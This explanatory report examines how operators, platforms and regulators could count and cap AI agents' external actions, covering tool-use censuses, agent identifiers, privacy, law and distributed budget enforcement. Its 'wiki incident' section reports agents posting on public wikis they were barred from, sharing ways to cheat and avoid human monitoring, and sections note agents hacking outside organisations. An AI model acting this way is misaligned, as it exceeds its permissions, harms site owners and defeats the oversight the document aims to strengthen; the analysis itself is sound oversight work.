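The 65% comes from Stein's census. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, searched GitHub and a public registry for MCP servers and found 19,388 genuine ones with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning each sorted 100 items without seeing the model's answers, and their answers matched the model's 81% of the time. Action tools made up 36% of the total, but their share of use rose to 65%.

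The share starts at 27% in Stein's paper and at 24% in the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same project, and rises to 65% in both. The summary probably describes an earlier run of the analysis, since its numbers for payment servers and for tools that AI helped to write also differ slightly, and some of its series end a month earlier. Downloads were only about 80,000 in January 2025, compared with 14 million in February 2026, so reclassifying one popular server could easily have moved the early share by a few points.

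Stein measured use by downloads, counting each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, and had download figures for 3,854 of the servers. An agent that installs a server with six reading tools and four action tools therefore adds four uses of action tools, even if it never calls any of them. Action tools also include those that edit files or run code in a sandbox, which may not affect anyone else. And 13 servers accounted for 79% of the downloads from one of the two sources, so the result depends on a few labels being right. The census is good evidence that developers increasingly install tools that can act, but it does not measure how often agents act.

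Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) used a stricter definition and found that only 2.6% of 696,291 public tools could carry out an entire task from the US government's database of occupations. This figure is no use as an estimate of external actions, because a tool that sends emails can do plenty of harm without completing such a task.

Anthropic came closer to measuring actions. It randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents and had Claude judge each one in context. Claude judged 0.8% of them, or about 8,000 calls, irreversible. The typical example was an email to a customer. Privacy rules prevented staff from checking the underlying data by hand, and Anthropic could not tell real actions from tests. If an agent ordered a trade, for instance, it did not know whether anyone executed it.

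The 0.8% is a share of calls, so tasks with many small steps weigh heavily in it. Software engineering supplied nearly half the sample, and an agent may edit and test a program hundreds of times before releasing it. The figure also leaves out reversible actions that are still worth counting. A shop can correct a wrong price within the hour, but hundreds of customers may already have paid it.

Companies that connect agents to apps count every change, reversible or not, and get higher shares. In Composio's *Agents @ Work*, updated on 18 November 2026, reads made up 93% of the previous week's agent requests, while creating and updating made up 2.6% each and deleting 2.0%. At Atlassian, nearly a third of the more than five million tool calls each working day, or roughly 1.6 million, are writes such as creating work items, commenting and updating statuses. The 22% in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's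 benchmark runs falls between the two companies' shares.

Much of the gap between the two companies comes from the kind of work their agents do. Composio's agents make 1.8 reads for each write in customer support, 6 in code and issue tracking, 44 in email and 108 in calendars. More than 40% of its traffic is in communication apps, where agents mostly read. Teams use Jira to record what they have done and what comes next, so agents there have more to write.

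The share of writes probably also depends on the unit counted. Composio counts requests to an app, and fetching a long list of emails can take several requests. Atlassian counts tool calls, and one call can return a work item together with related documents and conversations. An agent that needs fewer calls to read has a higher share of writes, even if it makes the same changes. Neither company publishes the underlying data, and Atlassian's figure comes from a promotional post that presents a high share of writes as a selling point.

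A cap on all tool calls would therefore make a poor action budget. At Composio's ratios, a cap of 1,000 calls would allow about 357 writes in customer support but only 9 in calendars. An operator that wants to limit changes has to count writes separately.

### What operators can count today

An operator can count an action reliably if it has to go through a service that agents can't bypass. A mail server can count emails and their recipients, a broker can count orders, a bank or payment company can count payments, and a controlled release system can count releases. A platform can also count writes made through its API, as GitHub does with its points. The operator still has to choose a unit, and may need two. For example, a limit of 30 orders and $250,000 a day restricts both many small purchases and a single very large one.

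An operator can log every browser click, command and request to another company's agent, but the log gives only a rough count of external actions. A hundred commands may have no outside effect and the next one may have ten thousand, so the number of external actions can be higher or lower than the number of log entries. The number of people who see a public post or use a released library can also only be estimated, usually too late to prevent anything.

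Nobody can count the actions people take on an agent's advice. Anyone can count the cryptocurrency transfers on a public ledger, but the ledger does not show which of them an AI system made. An operator can cap its own agents' transfers if it controls the signing key. If someone else runs a copy of the model with their own key, the operator cannot block those transfers or add them to its total.

The share of actions that operators can count only roughly is probably growing. In Stein's census, general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run any code, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. Of the downloads of general-purpose servers, 94% included tools that can act. Stein expects tracking by tool to become less informative if this continues, because it cannot classify what agents do with general-purpose tools.

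## Who can see the actions and keep the total?

Even an action that is easy to count can go uncounted, because someone has to see it, know whose it is and be able to refuse it in time. Suppose a bicycle shop's agent orders 200 tyres from a wholesaler's website and pays by card. The agent runs on a model that the shop rents from the model's developer. At least six parties could record the purchase, and each would know different details about it.

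| Party | What it sees | What it misses | Can it refuse the order beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | The tool call that asks for the order | Whether the order went through | Yes, if the model runs on its servers |
| Operator (the shop) | The tool call and the wholesaler's reply | What other operators' agents do | Yes |
| Platform (the wholesaler's website) | The order and the shop's account | Which model placed it, or whether a person did | Yes |
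| Card network | The amount, the card and the seller | What the shop bought, and payments that go another way | Yes, together with the card's bank |
| Recipient (the warehouse clerk) | One order to pack | How many other warehouses got one | Seldom |
| Regulator | Nothing, unless someone reports it | Almost everything | No, though it may be able to withdraw the model |

### Developers and operators

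A developer that runs its model on its own servers can see more requests than anyone else. Every tool call by every customer's agent leaves those servers as text, so the developer could count the calls and withhold the next one. But the customer's software carries out the call, and the developer learns the result only if that software sends it back. This is why Anthropic could not say whether anyone had executed the trades that its customers' agents ordered. If customers rent the model through a cloud company that keeps their traffic private, the developer may not see the requests either.

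The operator runs the software between the model and the outside world. It sees each request and its result, and it can refuse a call before it goes through, so it is the best place to count its own agents' actions. A shared ledger like Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's would be kept there. However, an operator knows nothing about the developer's other customers, so per-operator limits don't cap the model's total, just as per-agent limits don't cap an operator's. If 50,000 operators each held their agents to a combined 1,000 emails a day, the model could still send 50 million.

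Wikimedia reported that even big companies do not always know how much automated traffic they themselves send, because several of their teams may be collecting the same data. The report was in slides for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

### Platforms, networks and recipients

A platform sees the action and can refuse it, but often does not know the sender's identity. It knows the account or network address, and the request includes the model's name only if the sender chooses to add it.

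The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that filling this gap takes a lot of work. Wikipedia allows bots to edit if their owners disclose them and the volunteer editors approve. In October 2026, the foundation announced that OpenAI's agents had tried to edit pages without disclosure or approval (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). The agents had also made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of data queries, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation began to investigate only after press reports about similar behaviour elsewhere. It complained about the effort this took and pointed out that many smaller sites lack the resources to do the same.

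A platform can ban an agent without knowing who runs it, because a ban applies to the account. According to Gizmodo, Wikipedia's editors banned one agent, whose owner then objected to both the ban and the editors' attempts to find out who was running it. A shared budget would require knowing who the owner is, because otherwise the same owner could open ten accounts and get ten budgets.

Each platform also sees only its own part of the total. If an agent fleet posts 50 messages on each of 200 sites, it posts 10,000 in all, but each site sees only 50.

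Payment and message networks have broader coverage. A card network handles purchases at millions of sellers, and the bank that issued the card approves or declines each one before the goods ship. A large mail provider receives messages from many senders and can reject them before delivery. Brokers hold a similar position in share trading. But each network handles only one kind of action, so a card network would have no record of an agent deleting a customer database. And when the bicycle shop's agent pays with the shop's card, the payment looks the same as one the owner made.

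Each of the many recipients knows little. A person who gets a strange email cannot tell whether a million others got it too. Recipients can complain, and enough complaints may alert a platform, but by then the messages have arrived. Regulators mostly depend on what companies, journalists and the public tell them.

### The wiki incident of 2026

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI ran agents on web research tasks. The agents were allowed to read public websites but not to post on them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). They posted anyway, mostly on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. They left answers for one another, apparently because their tasks had a time limit, and some also shared ways to cheat and avoid human monitoring. OpenAI later confirmed the incident.

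OpenAI was both developer and operator here, so no customer's software stood between it and the actions. That made it the party best placed to keep a complete count.

Published figures for the number of edits vary. Reuters, which broke the story, reported more than 15,000. The Nightingale collective, the researchers who discovered the posts, found about 17,000 suspected agent edits on DseWiki and about 18,000 posts on all the sites they examined, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Several reports, including Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), give 18,000 for DseWiki alone, which seems to be a mix-up of the two totals.

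The reported durations differ for a similar reason. According to tbreak, the agents first tried to edit on 11 May and first succeeded on DseWiki on 24 May. The timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) shows activity dropping to zero on 22 June, then a last flurry on 1 and 2 July. Activity on the wiki therefore spanned 40 days, which Ars Technica calls six weeks. Counting from the first attempt gives 53 days, or roughly the two months that other reports mention.

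The errors are worse in an official database, the AI incident monitor kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. AI writes the monitor's summaries. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the events in spring 2024. A second entry on the same events, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), dates their start to May 2023. Both years are wrong, and anyone counting incidents from these entries would count this one twice.

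The volunteer moderator of a German wiki that AI agents were editing noticed spam on 2 June, Business Today reports, and spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one at a time. On 16 June the activity surged to about 13,000 edits in a week, more than one a minute. At the peak, the moderator was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. *The Next Web*'s first report, *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026), said instead that the edits went undetected until late August.

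OpenAI may have noticed next. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the edits stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to the company. The researchers infer that staff found the activity and shut the agents down. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the edits, but Reuters' sources say it was some weeks before the story appeared on 4 September. This could mean that whoever stopped the agents in June did not tell senior officials, or that the researchers' inference is wrong.

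The two outsiders who found the posts in late August had no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's systems. Stan (2026) notes in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that they were searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agents, and that no automated monitoring had caught the edits.

#### Would a count have raised the alarm?

Almost any count of edits on the wiki itself would have revealed the agents' activity. DseWiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Even outside the week of the surge, the agents averaged over 100 edits a day. A site-wide cap of 50 edits a day would have limited them to 2,000 over the 40 days without inconveniencing anyone else. But people seldom set up alerts on a site that nobody uses, and the agents could have moved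 to another one.

A limit on each contributor would have done much less. Ars Technica reports 3,700 different self-chosen names on the messages, or about five messages per name. If each name belonged to one agent, a typical agent would have stayed within a limit of ten messages for the entire period.

OpenAI had no need to estimate a limit on outside posts, because the right number was zero. The first successful edit, on 24 May, would have exceeded that limit 23 days before the surge, but the counter would have caught it only if it had registered the edit as a write. OpenAI's controls let these edits pass as reading, and a counter that relied on the same distinction would still have shown zero after 17,000 edits. Such a count could do harm, because a manager who sees a zero has less reason to look further.

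Counting all requests, however labelled, would have included the edits, but also the millions of ordinary page views that the same kind of work produces. Sorting the requests by destination would have helped, since thousands of visits to a nearly inactive wiki look odd. Such visits are not proof of anything, though, because agents that attempt the same research question thousands of times may well all consult the same obscure page.

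A better check is to compare two independent records, as a bookkeeper compares the company's ledger with the bank statement. Comparing OpenAI's records with the wiki's public edit history would have revealed a mismatch, which would have shown that the counter was missing a channel. But this requires knowing which wiki to look at.

Nobody seems to know the full list of sites yet. Within days of the first report, the researchers had added ten more sites, and a group of volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Most of these finds consisted of a handful of posts, and many lack independent confirmation. The volunteers could read the posts but usually could not tell whose agents had written them. One of the sites, a high-school chemistry wiki, had close to 30 edits between May and July, according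 to *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI did not answer directly when Reuters asked how many sites the agents had used, according to the version of the story on Euronext.

### Joining the two views

Matching the developer's records to the platform's requires a label that appears in both, because the developer's records show what a model requested but not the outcome, while the platform's show the outcome but not which model was involved. An agent identifier is one such label. It is sent with the action and identifies the party responsible for it, and ideally also the model and the instance.

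The labels in common use are weak evidence of who is acting. Web software is identified by a line of text that can contain any name. About half the accounts on DseWiki had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone could have chosen those names. Network addresses are harder to fake but often too broad. eSecurity Planet reports that 98.5% of the suspected edits to the wiki came from addresses of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which rents computers to many companies. A cap on all edits from Azure would have applied to nearly all the agents' edits, but also to those of every other Azure customer.

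Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, replaces the claimed name with a cryptographic signature. It works in four steps:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its own website.
2. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign each request, together with the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time.
3. The site fetches the published key and checks the signature.
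4. If the signature is valid, the site knows that the holder of the secret key sent the request, and it can charge the request to that holder's budget.

The expiry time soon makes a copied signature useless. The scheme builds on a general 2024 standard for signing web requests. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group for the scheme. The same year, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began checking these signatures, and OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests.

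The signature identifies whoever holds the signing key. If a travel company signs its agents' requests, the airline can tell that the travel company sent them but not whose model wrote them. That is enough for a budget on one operator's agents, but a budget on a model would also require every operator to declare truthfully which model it uses. Signing is also voluntary. A site can refuse unsigned software only if it can distinguish that software from a person using a browser, and agents increasingly use browsers too.

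The card networks have their own schemes. Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025. It replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number that works only for a particular agent and within the permissions the cardholder gave. Mastercard can therefore recognise an agent's payments and decline any that exceed those permissions. Visa followed in October 2025 with its Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses Web Bot Auth-style signatures to let a shop check that Visa has approved a visiting agent.

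These schemes come closer to a usable budget than anything on the open web, because the network already handles every card payment and declines some of them. It would only need to add up the payments marked as coming from an agent. But when an agent types an ordinary card number into a checkout form, the payment carries no mark, and the network attributes it to the cardholder. The total of marked payments is therefore a minimum, like GitHub's count of the agents it detects.

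These measures would probably not have caught OpenAI's wiki agents, because signatures only help a site that checks them, and nobody was maintaining a site like DseWiki well enough to do that. Still, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief request after its investigation was a modest version of the same idea. It asked AI companies to run their systems so that non-profit sites can easily identify them and choose how to deal with them.

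### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. They receive no requests from the copies that other people run, so they do not know how many instances exist or what those instances do.

Building a counter into the model would not help. A model only produces text, so the software around it has to do any counting, and whoever runs the model can change or replace that software. Users also retrain downloaded models and pass the results on, so it is unclear which versions should share a total.

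Suppose 10,000 people download a model and each runs 100 instances, with each instance sending 20 emails a day. Together they send 20 million emails a day, but each person sends only 2,000. The model's developer sees none of these emails. A company that rents out computers can see that its processors are busy, but not which work sends email. Mail providers see the messages but have no reason to connect one user's with another's.

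Budgets are still possible for parts of this activity. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can count its own agents' actions as it would with a rented one, and arguably better, because all the records are on its own machines. A bank can cap payments from an account regardless of which model, if any, is behind them. But nobody can keep a total for a model whose weights are public. Each budget has to belong to an account holder, and the sum over all account holders has no upper limit.

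### What central counting costs in privacy

A central count of AI actions would also be a record of what people and companies do. Even an entry with only an account, a time and a kind of action can reveal a lot. If a small firm's agent suddenly sends 40 messages to a law office that handles bankruptcies, the entries suggest that the firm may be in financial trouble, even without the text of the messages.

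Much of the text may also be needed, because a command has to be read before it can be classified. Privacy rules restrict such reading, as they did in Anthropic's study of tool calls. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI study that searched for model failures in real conversations but used only those whose users' settings allowed it. That limit is reasonable for research, which can learn from a sample. But if a third of users opted out of a budget's count, the cap would not cover their agents' actions.

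Each company operating AI systems could instead count its own actions and report only the total to a central counter. If three companies report 400, 250 and 350 emails in an hour, the central counter learns that they sent 1,000 emails, but not who wrote to whom. It would have to trust the reports, though, and hourly totals arrive too late for it to refuse the email that exceeded the limit. To refuse actions in time, it would have to either approve each one beforehand, which creates the detailed record again, or give each company an allowance in advance.

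Identifiers can also make it harder to stay anonymous. Many websites let people read and write without giving a name. If sites begin to require signatures from all automated visitors, a dissident or whistleblower who uses an agent may have to choose between being identifiable and being locked out.

### What the law and the laboratories require

No law or laboratory safety framework appears to require anyone to keep a total of AI systems' external actions, or to cap one.

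OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, sorts models into tiers by capability. For loss of control, the tiers depend on factors such as how well a model can work alone and evade monitoring. OpenAI relies on monitoring to find incidents, and it also lists regulators and the press among the ways it might learn of one. The framework sets no ceiling on the number of actions for any tier. The safety frameworks that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published also start from dangerous capabilities. On 16 September, after the wiki incident, OpenAI added a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of such cases. The reports cover particular episodes and don't keep a running total of ordinary actions.

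In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach, and both laws focus on catastrophes. OpenAI's framework, written partly to comply with the Californian law, covers severe harm such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Posts on a dormant wiki would not approach that threshold, however many there were. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws would not cover such events. At a Senate hearing in the autumn, Greig reports, members of both parties suggested making AI companies liable for damage their agents cause. Liability would at least give the companies a reason to keep a total of their agents'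 actions.

The EU's rule on serious incidents comes closest to a duty to count actions. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and attack, and track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, explains how to comply. Neither document limits the number of actions. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, require automatic logs but don't require anyone to total the entries.

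The Act itself requires only that incidents be reported "without undue delay", a phrase quoted in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The specific deadlines are in the code of practice, which allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Nolan wrongly attributes to Article 55 a limit of 15 days, or two for the most serious incidents.

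This reporting duty depends on harm, not on the number of actions. A single agent's break-in to a company's servers can require a report within days, while 17,000 unauthorised posts may require none. According to The Next Web, the wiki incident doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. OpenAI still filed a report about it, and the Commission confirmed the filing on 7 September without saying when the report had arrived. OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv, which adds that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require one. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's breach of the software platform Hugging Face in July was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

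Since August the Commission has had powers to enforce these rules. A spokesman said in September that it can restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). These powers can stop all of a model's future actions in the EU at once, but they can't block only the next one. By mid-October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations during the summer, including how the companies monitor the use of their models (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*). Whether the Act covers models that escape from a test at all is in dispute (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). If a duty to count actions covered only models already on the market, it would be similarly unclear whether it applied to the agents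 on the German wiki, because they were working for OpenAI itself.

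## How can one total be enforced across thousands of instances?

An operator that can see and refuse every action its agents take may still exceed its budget, because reading a shared count and changing it are separate steps. Suppose the count shows one email left. Instance A reads the count and sends an email. Before the software records that email, instance B reads the same count and sends another. Both instances read the count correctly, but together they have sent two emails on a budget of one. The final count may not show the extra email. If A and B work from separate copies of the count, each copy goes from 1 to 0, and merging them gives 0, as Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*.

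In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) produced this fault on purpose. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units of money, and each made one request that cost 23. All three checked the budget before any of them recorded its cost, so together they spent 69. This happened in all 30 trials. It never happened when a lock made the other agents wait while each one checked the budget and set money aside in a single step. Khan's settings left almost nothing to chance, so the 30 trials are closer to one demonstration than to 30 independent results. The faulty code caused no overspending when the budget was 69 or more, so a test with a generous budget would have missed the fault. Khan also catalogued 110 budget problems from public agent-software projects, 11 of which involve work handed out to several agents in this way.

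### How far a late count overshoots

If instances together act r times a second, and each action takes d seconds to appear in the count that the software checks, about r × d extra actions go through after the true total reaches the cap. At 200 actions a second and a delay of five seconds, the excess is about 1,000 actions, which is 10% of a budget of 10,000 but 200% of a budget of 500. An operator could allow for this by stopping 1,000 actions early, but the margin has to match the peak rate, and an event that triggers many instances at once can push that rate far above any in the operator's records.

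Commercial services openly accept that some actions will exceed the limit. The data company Databricks describes how this happens with its gateway for AI models and tools in *Apply rate limits to model and MCP services*. The gateway records a request only after sending the response, so requests that arrive together can all pass. Each copy of the service also enforces the limit separately. Cloudflare warns that its counters can lag by up to a few seconds. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says the delay for its web firewall is usually under 30 seconds but can be several minutes. At 200 actions a second, a 30-second delay would let 6,000 extra actions through.

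Such limits mainly protect servers from overload, and a short burst followed by a pause does a server little harm. Databricks notes that the average rate settles at the limit over a longer period. But if the actions are payments, a later pause does not recover the money already sent over the limit.

### A central counter, fixed shares or lent blocks

Suppose an operator limits its AI instances to a total of 10,000 emails a day and routes their requests through 100 gateways, machines that can forward or refuse each request. The operator could enforce the total in three ways.

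With a central counter, every gateway must get approval from one machine before sending each email. The machine checks the count and deducts one in a single step, so the total is exact. One machine is usually fast enough. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's ledger handled a few hundred thousand reservations a second on one computer, although it kept its records only in memory. A counter that has to survive crashes must also write each entry to disk, and the gateways have to wait for its answer over the network. *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (2025), which looks for ways to share a quota without a coordinator, argues that a central machine only moves the bottleneck, because that machine then needs protection from overload. If the central machine fails, all 100 gateways lose their count.

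With fixed shares, each gateway gets 100 emails in the morning and can send them without requesting permission again. The total cannot exceed 10,000. But a gateway that serves a busy customer may run out by ten o'clock while the other 99 have used little of their shares.

With lent blocks, the central counter lends each gateway 20 emails at a time. The gateway sends them without checking with the counter, then requests another block. The total cannot exceed the budget, because the counter deducts each block before any gateway can use it. With 100 gateways, at most 100 × 20 = 2,000 emails can sit unused at any moment.

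| Method | Largest possible overshoot | Requests to the central counter | Most units idle elsewhere when a gateway runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central counter | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Fixed shares of 100 | 0 | 100 | 9,900 |
| Lent blocks of 20 | 0 | 500 | 1,980 |

The block size sets the compromise between a central counter, which is the same as blocks of one, and fixed shares, which are the same as blocks of 100. An operator could also start with large blocks and shrink them as the budget runs down, since idle units matter most near the end.

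The idea behind lending comes from databases. In 1986, a database updating a stock count typically locked the record until the order was complete, so no other order could change it. O'Neil, in *The Escrow Transactional Method*, proposed locking only the quantity the order needed. The order sets an amount aside, uses some or all of it, and returns the rest. The database judges every request by the lowest stock that could result from the orders still open. In O'Neil's example, the stock is 100 and a first order sets aside 50. The database refuses a second order for 50 that requires at least 20 to remain, because nothing would remain if both orders went through. It then grants a request for 20 that requires at least 30 to remain.

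O'Neil compared this to a company that does business on several continents. The company moves the money for one deal into a separate account, so if a hurricane cuts off the other party, only that sum is stuck.

*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) applied escrow to databases with copies in several places. Each copy holds rights to subtract a certain amount from a shared counter and can transfer unused rights to another copy. Gateways could do the same with emails, with idle gateways transferring rights to busy ones. According to *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018), an overview of such databases, this is safe as long as the rights handed out never add up to more than the counter's value.

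### Reserve, confirm and cancel

Even with an exact counter, counting an action only after it happens is too late to refuse it, and counting it beforehand includes some actions that never happen. Software usually handles this with a reservation. It sets aside a unit of the budget before the action, confirms the reservation once the action has happened, and cancels it if the action definitely has not.

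*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, distinguishes a reservation from a preliminary check. The check can reject requests that cannot fit within the budget, but it sets nothing aside, so two requests can both pass it and compete for the same unit of the budget.

A reservation can cover several levels. Suppose an agent has made 30 of its 40 permitted payments, its team 199 of 200, and the company 8,000 of 10,000. When the agent asks to pay an invoice, the software reserves one payment at each level because all three have room. A second agent on the same team then asks to make a payment. The software refuses because the team has no payments left, even though the second agent and the company still have room. If the bank rejects the first payment, the software cancels the reservation at all three levels and the second agent can try again. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's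 ledger checks and reserves at every level in one indivisible step, so a refusal at the company level cannot leave a reservation at the levels below.

Lending blocks is awkward when a budget has several levels, because a gateway needs a separate block for each team it serves. With ten teams, 100 gateways and blocks of 20 units, the gateways could request 20,000 units, twice the whole budget. The blocks would have to be much smaller, or each team would have to use only a few gateways.

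#### Crashes and lost replies

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) designed a similar procedure against attacks that trick agents into reading and writing text needlessly. Their budget counts that text, but the order of steps also suits external actions. The gateway saves the reservation and the intended request to disk, records that it is about to send, and then sends. If it crashes before making that record, nothing has gone out and it can cancel safely after restarting. If it crashes later, the action may or may not have happened.

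Zhu and Wang show why it isn't safe to return the unit after a timeout. Suppose two agents, A and B, may make one payment each. B makes its payment. A sends its payment request but gets no reply. After a timeout, the software treats A's payment as failed and returns A's unit to the common budget, and B uses it for another payment. Then A's original payment goes through, which makes three payments on a budget of two. A longer timeout does not solve the problem, because the sender still can't tell a slow payment from a failed one.

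Zhu and Wang therefore keep the unit counted against the budget until the receiving service proves that the action happened or that it never will. If no proof arrives, the unit is never returned to the budget. They checked the rules with a formal model and with experiments that crashed the software at difficult moments, and the total stayed within the budget. When they put the timeout refund back, their tests caught the error. Their guarantee assumes that agents cannot bypass the gateway and that the receiving service reports accurately. An operator can ensure accurate reporting more easily from its own mail server than from a stranger's website.

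This wastes some capacity. If 1% of 10,000 emails a day end with an unknown outcome, the operator may lose up to 100 units a day on emails that were never sent.

#### Retries

A retry should carry the same identifier as the original request, so that the receiving service performs the action once and the budget counter records it once. Two different requests could still use the same unit of the budget, so each identifier has to belong to one reservation.

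Chen and colleagues also ensure that an agent can't get a fresh budget by failing. Restarting a task or renaming the agent does not renew its allowance. All interrupted tasks in a run share a separate pool for recovery, which is never refilled, and the number of attempts is fixed in advance. If an action's outcome is unknown, the software must find out what happened before trying again. For a payment, this could mean looking for the transfer in the bank's records.

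#### When the arithmetic itself is wrong

All these procedures depend on simple arithmetic, which can also go wrong. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a small software library that controls which tools an agent may use at each step. When an agent hands part of its work to another, the library gives the second agent a budget and subtracts that amount from the first agent's. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 10 tool calls left could hand over −90 and end up with 10 − (−90) = 100. That version also let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. Version 0.0.4 fixed both faults.

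Banning negative numbers solves this case, but some systems need them. O'Neil's warehouse used them for returned stock, but kept them in a separate pool and did not let other orders draw on returned goods until the return was complete. A budget that gives units back for cancelled actions likewise needs to withhold them until the cancellation is complete, or an agent could use the returned units and then complete the original action.

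### When gateways cannot reach the counter

If the central counter or the network to it fails, each gateway can either block all actions or allow them all. Blocking them keeps the budget intact but causes an outage for every customer. Allowing them removes the cap until the fault is fixed, so an attacker could exceed the budget by disabling the counter. Heavy traffic can also disable it, as happened to one of GitHub's components in August, so the cap may disappear during the kind of burst it was meant to contain.

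Lent blocks make the choice less severe because each gateway can keep working until its block runs out. Together, the gateways can send at most 2,000 emails this way, all within the budget. That would last almost five hours if the day's 10,000 emails were spread evenly, but only ten seconds in a burst of 200 a second. Larger blocks would last longer but leave more units idle on ordinary days.

Once a gateway has used up its block, it must again either refuse actions or risk exceeding the total. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can avoid this choice, because a gateway cut off from the others cannot determine whether another has already taken the last unit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest separating hard budgets, which refuse any action that the counter cannot approve, from advisory budgets, which add up actions afterward and so cannot prevent harm. An operator might reasonably use a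 hard budget for payments and software releases, and an advisory one for appointment reminders.

### Who gets what is left

The simplest rule is first come, first served. Nobody has to decide how to divide the total, but the rule favours whoever acts early. If the limit is 10,000 emails and the marketing team's agents send 9,900 newsletters at nine in the morning, the fraud team has only 100 emails left to warn customers about stolen cards.

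Separate limits for each team do not necessarily guarantee any team a share of the total. Databricks lets customers set limits for individual users and groups, but once traffic exceeds the limit for the whole service, the gateway blocks everyone, so a user who is allowed 50 requests a minute may get none. To be sure it can send its emails, the fraud team needs a reserved share, say 500 units that no other team can use. On a quiet day those units go unused unless the operator releases them to the other teams in the evening.

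An auction would let teams bid for the remaining units with internal credits, so that the units go to the teams that value them most. It suits planned work better than emergencies, because bidding takes time and a team may have already spent its credits. Auctions are also risky if the agents do the bidding, because an agent stuck in a loop or following an attacker's instructions may bid as much for a useless email as another agent bids for an urgent one.

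Emergencies require a way to exceed the limit, such as the human-approved exceptions in the fleet simulation. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler count these against a separate allowance, which leaves the ordinary budget unchanged. They also limit the number of exceptions, because a tired manager may otherwise approve everything. A standing exemption is more convenient but has no upper limit. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes an optional cap on how often each user can start an agent workflow. By default, the cap exempts everyone with write access to the project, which would include an attacker who takes over one of their accounts.

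### Using up the budget as an attack

With a shared budget, any one instance can stop all the others from acting. If the budget is 10,000 emails a day, an instance stuck in a loop that sends ten a second will use it up in less than 17 minutes, and thousands of other instances cannot send any until the next day. The cap still limits total emails, but it lets one instance's fault block the rest. A hostile instance could do this deliberately, and a smaller budget would make it easier.

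An attacker may be able to block other instances through one that reserves units and never confirms or cancels them, while the count of sent emails stays at zero. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler would let old reservations expire. To avoid the late-payment problem, this should apply only to reservations whose request has not yet gone out. An attacker who controls a website that the agents use could still accept their requests and never reply, so that each request keeps a unit reserved. An operator can limit this by capping the number of unresolved actions for each destination.

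The main defence is a limit on each account within the shared total, like the 5% limit in the fleet simulation. With a budget of 10,000 units, one account could use at most 500, so an attacker would need 20 accounts to use it all. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed standard for agents' access to tools, requires a limit for each combination of access key and network address, partly to contain the damage from a stolen key. It also requires that refused requests have no side effects.

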